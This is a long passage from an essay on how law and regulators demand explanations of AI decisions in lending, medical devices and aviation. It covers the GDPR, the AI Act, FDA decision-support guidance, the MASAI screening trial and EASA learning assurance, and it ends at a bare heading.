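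The bank still has to choose which difference to report. The decorator might have got the loan if she had earned 8,000 euros more, or if she had closed one credit card. Knowing about the card would be much more useful to her, but the bank might prefer to mention her income. It could also retrain the model before she reapplies, and then neither change would guarantee approval.

Suppose a hospital refuses a 78-year-old woman a heart operation because a model estimates her risk of dying in surgery at 30 per cent, and the hospital's limit is 20. Telling her that she would have qualified at 70 would be true but wouldn't help her. It would be more useful for her to ask whether her record wrongly lists kidney disease, or whether the model learned from very few women her age. She may also think the limit is wrong for her, because she expects to die within a year without the operation. She could raise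 the same issues about a surgeon's estimate, and she should get equally good answers in both cases.

The model does add a risk that the patient can't investigate, because it might have learned a misleading pattern like the one about asthma and pneumonia. Even an accurate list of the factors in her case might not reveal such a pattern. The hospital owes it to her to look for these faults, and it should have specialists examine and test the model before anyone uses it on patients.

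### What the law requires

Laws differ in who receives information and what it must contain. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. American lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Canada's bank supervisor has issued Guideline E-23 on the risks of using models.

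| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The affected person, on request | The logic of the system as applied to her data | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Information about its use, including how to interpret its output | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee it | Information about its use, including its limits and how to override it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
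| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | The main factors in the case | Now |
| Guideline E-23 | The bank's own managers and reviewers | Explanation of the model in proportion to its risk | From May 2027 |

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) acknowledged that no single provision has that name, but said the right exists because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025.

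The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she might not understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

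The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason the company thought of afterwards. On this point, as Günther and Kasirzadeh would want, the court requires more of an automated system than anyone can check in a human loan officer. But the court suggests a form of explanation close to the one Zerilli and colleagues prefer.

The right applies mainly to systems that replace human decisions, which *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) distinguishes from systems that support them. This part of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The decorator would therefore probably be covered, but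 the heart patient might not be if a surgeon weighed the model's estimate with other evidence and made up her own mind.

### The AI Act's articles and their dates

Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The suppliers' instructions have to cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, and reject an output or stop the system. Both articles are about the reasons a decision-maker needs, and neither entitles the decorator to any information.

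Both would have applied to many systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most when a person made the final decision with a system's help. If a public authority used a listed system to decide eligibility for health care, a patient could ask the authority for an explanation. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

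It isn't clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the postponement appears to cover only the chapter on high-risk systems, which doesn't include Article 86. But that chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system has that status until those rules apply. An applicant who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR if it covers her case.

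### Credit decisions in the United States and Canada

Regulation B requires an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

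These duties apply whatever kind of model the lender uses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, said in 2022 that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complicated to explain. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend the regulation dealt with discrimination and related matters, not the duty to give reasons.

The reasons can still be very brief. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may list "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. The decorator could learn from such a notice that her debts were a problem, and check her credit report for the debt she had paid off. She couldn't learn how much less she would have to owe to get the loan, as she could from the explanation the EU court suggested.

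Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply Guideline E-23 to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The regulator will expect them to keep a record of their models, including those that use AI, and to rate each model's risk. The riskier a model is, the more thoroughly they should document, review and monitor it, and the more closely they should consider whether people can explain its results. The guideline gives a refused borrower no right to any of this information, but it could indirectly help one who is self-employed if the bank's reviewers discover that the model treats self-employed people badly.

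## What explanation does medicine require?

Canada's bank supervisor expects more explanation for riskier models. In the United States, a company can sell software that advises doctors without showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any evidence that it works, if doctors can check the basis of the advice and the software meets three other conditions.

Congress created this exemption in 2016 by changing the legal definition of a medical device. The U.S. Code now excludes decision-support software that meets all four conditions below. Faruq and Deoras (2026), both of the FDA, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* how the agency applies these conditions.

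| Condition | Example of software that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | A program that detects an irregular heartbeat from an ECG trace |
| It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines | A program that uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
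| It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations | An app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes to use themselves |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them | A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing what information it used |

Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device. Unless the risk is low, its maker generally has to show the FDA before selling it that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, or supply enough evidence of its own. Under the first condition, a network that reads images of moles or chest X-rays is always a device, however well its maker explains it.

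### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions drew criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. The FDA replaced it in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency intends to apply the law.

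One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, because it directs the doctor instead of offering her options. But the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

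The difference is how much time the doctor has. The FDA used to consider urgency under the third condition and now considers it under the fourth. It reasons that a doctor in a hurry probably can't review the basis of a recommendation, and that people rely too much on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full document, describes what doctors should be given to review the basis for recommendations from software for non-urgent use. The maker should identify the information the software uses and explain in plain language how it reaches recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The doctor should also get relevant facts about the individual patient and be told what data are missing. The FDA accepts other approaches if they let the doctor review the basis independently.

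### One sepsis score, with and without its reasons

Suppose a company sells a model that alerts nurses when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis. One version lists the measurements that raised the patient's score, and another shows only the score. Both versions are devices, and the list of measurements wouldn't exempt the first. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of software that fails the third and fourth conditions, because it delivers a specific, urgent warning.

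Now suppose the company adapts the model for routine appointments. It uses diagnoses, past infections and single laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis over the next year, then lists options for the doctor to consider, such as a vaccination or an earlier check-up. The doctor doesn't have to decide within minutes, so it matters whether the doctor can review the basis for the model's output.

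In one version, the doctor can see which parts of the record the model uses, which patients it was trained on and how well it predicted sepsis in groups like this patient's. The doctor can also see that kidney disease and two recent infections had the most influence on this patient's prediction, and that a kidney test is missing. The company could reasonably argue that this version isn't a device.

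The other version uses the same model and prints the same options without that information. It would probably be a device, judging by the FDA's example of a mammogram program. The developers trained that program on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its labelling identified its purpose and users. But the doctor couldn't tell exactly what information the program used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables had most influenced its recommendations. The FDA concluded that she couldn't review the basis for the recommendations.

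Both versions of the sepsis score are right equally often. The law treats them differently because it relies on the doctor to catch the first version's mistakes and on the regulator to check the second before doctors use it. Relying on the doctor makes sense for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline and compare it with the patient's results. It makes less sense for a learned model, because the doctor can confirm that the patient has kidney disease but can't easily tell whether the model gave it the right weight. The experiments with biased models and unsupported diagnoses suggest that doctors often miss errors even when they have an explanation.

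The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so a neural network isn't automatically excluded from the exemption. But the guidance doesn't specify how faithfully a developer must describe the "key variables". A developer might supply Shapley values, and a doctor might mistake them for causes of the disease.

Congress let the government bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The government must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. In making that finding, it must consider how severe the harm could be and whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

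### What the maker of an opaque device has to show

The maker of the urgent sepsis alert has to state its intended use, which determines what evidence is relevant, but doesn't have to make its calculations readable. A model for adults on ordinary wards would need different evidence if the maker wanted to sell it for newborns. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a learned model that helps doctors assess the risk of sepsis, for use alongside other clinical information.

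The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers of such devices test performance on data that represent the intended patients, and report results for relevant subgroups, such as different ages, sexes and races. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness. If a model detects sepsis in 90 per cent of 900 septic patients under 80, but in only 50 per cent of 100 older ones, it still detects 86 per cent of cases overall.

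The label should describe such weaknesses, the inputs the device needs, and the situations it isn't suitable for. After the device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. The draft also encourages makers to monitor performance, since patients and hospital practices can change.

A retrained model may behave differently from the one the FDA examined. Since 2022, American law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan. For the sepsis alert, the plan might allow yearly retraining on the same measurements, as long as each new version catches at least as many infections as the old one in every listed subgroup. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again, but it would normally need a new application to extend the alert to children.

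None of these requirements obliges a maker to give a reason for each output, and American, European and British device law generally doesn't either. A maker with the necessary evidence and controls can put an opaque device on the market. However, the FDA may ask for explanatory information if a device would be unsafe without it, and a patient in Europe may have a separate data-protection right to an explanation of an automated decision.

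### A disclosure rule that the US government cut back

Hospitals often get predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records, as many did with Epic's sepsis model. In 2024, ONC, the US health department office that sets standards for such records, issued a rule about these tools. From January 2025, makers of certified record systems had to support 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, known risks, training data and test results. People often called the resulting summary a model card. The rule also required makers to manage the tools' risks, but it didn't require a reason for each prediction.

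In December 2025, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing these requirements. The American Hospital Association asked the department to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the wider package as a way to reduce developers' costs and support innovation.

The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026. It removes the model-card and risk-management requirements, effective 28 December 2026, but leaves out most of the other cuts ONC had proposed, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC based the removal partly on developers' reports that most clinical users weren't engaging with the material.

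That is a fair reason to doubt that model cards help a doctor at the bedside, but a weaker reason to abolish them, because the people most likely to need one are the staff who decide whether the hospital should use the tool. Even if no nurse ever opens the card, one specialist who notices that the model has never been tested on patients like the hospital's could prevent many errors.

Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because the market must now supply much of what certification used to guarantee. A large hospital group can probably negotiate for test results more easily than a small rural hospital. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)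 reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves. ONC may return to the subject in a later rule.

The cut doesn't change the FDA's conditions. A company that wants its routine sepsis score to be exempt from device regulation still has to let doctors review the basis for the score. But companies usually decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, so the FDA may never look at a score that a company has wrongly treated as exempt.

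### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Both versions of the routine sepsis score would be regulated in the European Union. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, predict or treat disease in individual patients, even if the doctor can review its reasoning.

The regulation classifies software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's compliance for software in class IIa or above. The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence, disclose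 remaining risks in the instructions, and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

This classification also helps determine whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. The Act's postponed duties on transparency and human oversight are due to apply to such systems in addition to the device rules.

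In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this arrangement. Its reform of the device regulation would put some software in lower risk classes and move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Supporters want to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission could still add similar requirements through device law, but the risk is that the duty to make output interpretable would depend on its choosing to do so. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the reform before it becomes law.

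The UK left the EU before the 2017 regulation took full effect, so Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European rules. The 2002 regulations put a good deal of diagnostic and decision-support software in the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance without an outside check. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

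The MHRA's *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme* (2022) includes a project, Glass Box, on how opacity affects the safety and effectiveness of AI. In joint principles on transparency, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada also ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". The regulators thus accept that sometimes nobody can supply the logic. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

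England's health service also sets standards that cover where software is used as well as the software itself. A supplier has to keep a log of the hazards its software could create and write a safety case arguing that it has controlled them. A hospital that installs the software must do the same for its own wards. For example, nurses might miss the sepsis alert because they get too many other alerts, a hazard that nobody could find by studying the model's calculations.

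### The MASAI trial

Regulators can accept opaque devices more comfortably if trials show that patients do well when doctors use the devices, which is the kind of evidence London wanted. Some of the strongest evidence of this kind comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden.

Swedish screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used the commercial AI system Transpara. The system scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

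Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests. Under the protocol, they were to call back women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1 per cent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The system's score alone determined how many radiologists read each examination.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. A high number suggests that screening is missing dangerous tumours.

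| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group therefore needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was

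$$\frac{338}{338+82}\approx 80.5\%$$

with AI and 73.8 per cent without it.

The main question was whether the AI procedure would lead to noticeably more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher than under the standard procedure. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The top of that interval is just under the 20 per cent limit, which is good evidence that the procedure met it. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

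Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra tumours would presumably have gone unnoticed until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it doesn't show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

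Fewer invasive interval cancers occurred with AI (75 against 89), and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). This is encouraging, since a procedure that mainly found harmless tumours would probably have had little effect on these cancers. But the numbers are small, and the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

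The MASAI trial supports using an unexplained score to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations matter to the radiologists, because they saw marks on the images as well as scores and could check the marked areas. The trial had no group that saw scores without marks. It also did not test replacing the radiologists entirely with the system.

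### What the doctor has to answer for

Professional bodies ask doctors for reasons that the makers of their devices don't have to give. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. It expects them to be able to give a rationale when they follow an AI's recommendation, and to record why when they don't. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for decisions they make when using AI.

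A doctor can meet this demand without explaining the model. Suppose she gives a patient antibiotics after a high sepsis score. Citing the score alone wouldn't be enough, even if it was right. But she can add that the patient was feverish and confused, that the hospital had tested the score on similar patients, and that waiting for a laboratory result was riskier than treating. A colleague could challenge any of these reasons.

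The task is harder when the score disagrees with everything she can see. In June 2025 the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to give explanations that doctors can interpret and act on, and for independent experts, rather than the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable. This goes further than device law. If regulators applied this standard strictly, they might have to withhold a system that had done well in a trial like MASAI.

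An American patient who sues her doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonable doctor would have done. Whether the doctor followed or overrode a model doesn't by itself decide this, but overriding a model that turns out to be right may look bad to jurors. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) asked members of the public to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the system had missed it too. A doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to follow advice she doubts.

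The hospital may also be liable if it chose an unsuitable system or failed to maintain it, and the maker may be liable if its product was defective. In Britain, the health service normally pays compensation when its hospital employees are negligent, although the regulator can still discipline the doctor.

Opacity can make it very hard for a patient to prove that software was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect was likely, the court must presume one. The maker then has to rebut the presumption, which may be difficult for a company that can't explain its own model. Such a company therefore has a financial reason to keep good records of how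 it tested the model and what the model did.

Suppose a hospital laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units. Nobody updates the sepsis software, which treats the new numbers as normal and gives a very sick patient a low score. Her doctor sees that she is feverish and confused but sends her home because of the score. The doctor may be liable for ignoring the symptoms, and the hospital for failing to update the software. The maker may also be liable if its instructions never mentioned units, or if the software accepted impossible values without a warning. To decide who is liable, investigators would need the data the software received and the score it gave, but probably not the reasons behind the model's weights.

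## What explanation does aviation require, and how do nuclear power and automated driving compare?

Before conventional flight software flies, its makers must be able to trace every line of code to the requirement it serves. Nobody expects the maker of a hospital's sepsis software to give a similar account of what each number inside it is for, even when the software goes wrong.

### How authorities approve conventional flight software

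Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The amount of evidence it requires depends on the worst effect a fault could have. Software is Level A if a fault could cause the loss of the aircraft, Level B if a fault could create a hazardous situation, and so on down to Level E, where a fault has no effect on safety.

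TCAS, for example, must not advise a descent when the aircraft is within roughly 1,100 feet of the ground. The developers write this as a requirement and break it into more detailed ones: read the height, compare it with the limit, and block "Descend" if the height is lower. Programmers then write the code, and testers write tests from the requirements, perhaps one at 1,090 feet and one at 1,110. An auditor can trace the requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to its requirement. If a line has no requirement, either somebody forgot to write one or the software does something nobody asked for.

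Testers also measure how much of the code their tests ran. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software gives an alert only if the aircraft are close in height, little time remains and nothing has switched alerts off. These conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one where all three hold, and three where a different one fails each time. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also check what the software does when equipment fails or a sensor sends bad data.

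This kind of tracing explains what the code is for, but not always why the requirement is right. For example, the reasons behind some TCAS rules have been forgotten.

A neural network breaks the chain in a different place. Its code is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, which an auditor can easily trace. But its behaviour depends on the weights. The network that Julian and colleagues trained to copy the ACAS Xu table has about 600,000 of them, and no requirement corresponds to any particular one. Measuring how much code the tests exercised doesn't help either, because a handful of inputs will run every line, even if the weights are random numbers.

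Developers can still require that the network never advise a descent near the ground. They can test for this, or add an ordinary line of code afterwards to block such advice, but they can't point to the part of the network that meets the requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published by an industry committee in 2021, reviews how and why developers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, goes further and calls the requirement-driven approach unsuitable for certifying AI.

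### Learning assurance

The most detailed proposal for what to do instead is Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. It isn't binding, but it shows companies what the agency is likely to ask for.

Its central idea is learning assurance, planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must meet its requirements, work on cases that weren't in its training data, and cope with disturbances. EASA keeps the usual tracing for the whole system and for the ordinary software around the learned component.

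The developers first declare the learned part's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. They then show that their data are correct and cover those conditions, and that the trained model performs well enough on separate test data. They also have to check the version installed in the aircraft, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

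mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, reports that the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who can't link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred under conditions the system was built to handle. This is a much weaker link. A network can be wrong inside its domain, and knowing that a case fell inside it gives no reason for the output. But it gives an investigator something definite to check, and it can warn a pilot when she shouldn't rely on the system.

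Declaring the domain is also difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a learned component. A pilot understands "light rain", for example, but a developer has to translate it into measurable properties of camera images.

EASA accepts that these methods aren't yet good enough for the most critical software. It will initially refuse components that use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) at Levels A and B. It will allow unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, no higher than Level D. Where developers can't explain well enough how a component works, EASA also expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

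### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. It says engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need detailed information during development and after operation. Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers need information that helps them do their jobs while they use the system, which EASA calls operational explainability.

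For the first group, the developer has to identify who needs explanations and choose methods to provide them. The explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations as possible methods. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly change when the network's weights are random, so a developer would need to test the map as well as the network.

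Several of these objectives don't require an explanation in the ordinary sense. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output and monitor whether its inputs remain within the declared domain. It should also allow enough data to be recorded to reconstruct its inputs and outputs in order. Airlines can use the recordings to look for unsafe use, and designers can use them to detect when conditions have drifted from the training data. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash. Even if no one understands the weights, such recordings provide much of what Creel calls run transparency.

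What the user should be told depends on how much the system does by itself:

| EASA level | Example | Explanation the user needs during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that helps the crew spot other aircraft | No more than with existing equipment |
| 1B | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to decide whether to accept the suggestion |
| 2A | An assistant that sets up the aircraft for landing | Enough to work alongside it |
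| 2B | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

When a user does need an explanation, it should be clear, and relevant enough for her to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. She should be able to ask for more detail. The developer must also ensure that the explanation is valid. Issue 02 suggests ways to show that most of the other objectives have been met, but none for this one. This is a serious gap because an explanation can convince people without being faithful.

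When time is critical, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in giving the user an explanation in real time. The explanation can come afterwards, and training beforehand can teach the user enough about the system to interpret what it does. Elsewhere, however, EASA expects users in time-critical situations to need concise explanations. The two statements are compatible if the first covers decisions made within seconds and the other covers decisions made over several minutes. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" can't use a list of factors, but a crew with ten minutes to choose a diversion airport could use a line such as "nearest runway long enough for this weight".

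### A camera that looks for the runway

One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system that it studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera photographs the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the runway and estimates where its corners are. Ordinary software then uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

The developer following the guidance might declare that the system works in daylight, on paved runways, within a certain range of distances and angles. The images would have to cover all these conditions, including difficult combinations such as a low sun and a wet surface. If the aircraft approached a runway half covered in snow, the monitor should detect that the image was outside the declared domain and alert the crew.

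The system could draw the detected outline over the camera picture. A pilot who can see the runway can tell at a glance whether the outline lies on it, which makes the outline a useful explanation, like the routes drawn through the mazes. The outline wouldn't show her what made the network recognise the runway, and she couldn't check the outline in poor visibility.

An engineer needs to know more. If a saliency map suggests that the network relies on the approach lights, she can test this with pictures of the same runways with the lights off. If the estimates get worse, she can add more such pictures to the training data.

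### The European rules are still proposals

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. They set general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. They partly respond to the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems apply to most of aviation through EASA's own rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

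The proposal keeps the main ideas of Issue 02. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that operational explainability should help users understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Organisations would have to keep traceable records for investigations. The proposal would at first limit how critical a learned system can be, and would prevent safety-related systems from learning in service. A developer could still retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled process.

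Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb reported that EASA had still not published its responses when it held its AI conference in September. A second proposal will have to adapt the general standards to individual areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 had deferred and which was used to produce Project Bluebird's air traffic agent. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and Level 3 systems, which can act under remote human supervision or with nobody present.

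According to mefby, the draft keeps both kinds of explainability. It also suggests that, for some Level 3 systems, a separate oversight system could do the monitoring instead of a human. Nobody would then read the explanations written for pilots during the flight, but engineers and investigators would still need theirs. If the oversight system were a neural network, somebody would also have to justify relying on it.

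The draft would also let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a system clearly made flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. Alex London would probably approve, but the developer would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had flown much. mefby reports one possible source of that evidence, "shadow operations" that gather real-world data on the system.

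Neither document is law. For systems that only assist the crew, EASA considers its existing rules on cockpit design a valid starting point. Those rules require designers to prevent crew errors as far as possible and to help crews manage the errors they make.

### Pilots, the FAA and the industry standard

Pilots' organisations want a stricter rule. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA say that a black-box system, one whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or trace, is unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control or in maintenance. They also say that calling a system AI doesn't justify giving it less scrutiny than any other system.

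The demand for equal scrutiny is hard to dispute. What the ban excludes depends on what counts as understanding. An engineer can trace any ACAS X advice to the table entries behind it, but often can't say why those entries favour climbing. If tracing is enough, the ban permits ACAS X, and might also permit a neural network whose every multiplication someone had recorded. If people must be able to state the reasons, the ban could exclude a system that prevents more collisions than TCAS does.

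In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to extend existing safety methods step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. An authority can test learned AI before it enters service, but tests of learning AI may no longer apply once the system has changed. The FAA also wants people to stop describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with those who design and operate it. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and doesn't require any system to give reasons.

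Both authorities hope to rely on an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its joint committee has existed since 2019 and includes manufacturers, authorities and universities. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which the committee presented at an FAA meeting that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It isn't clear whether the committee met that target. EUROCAE has listed a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

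### Überlingen

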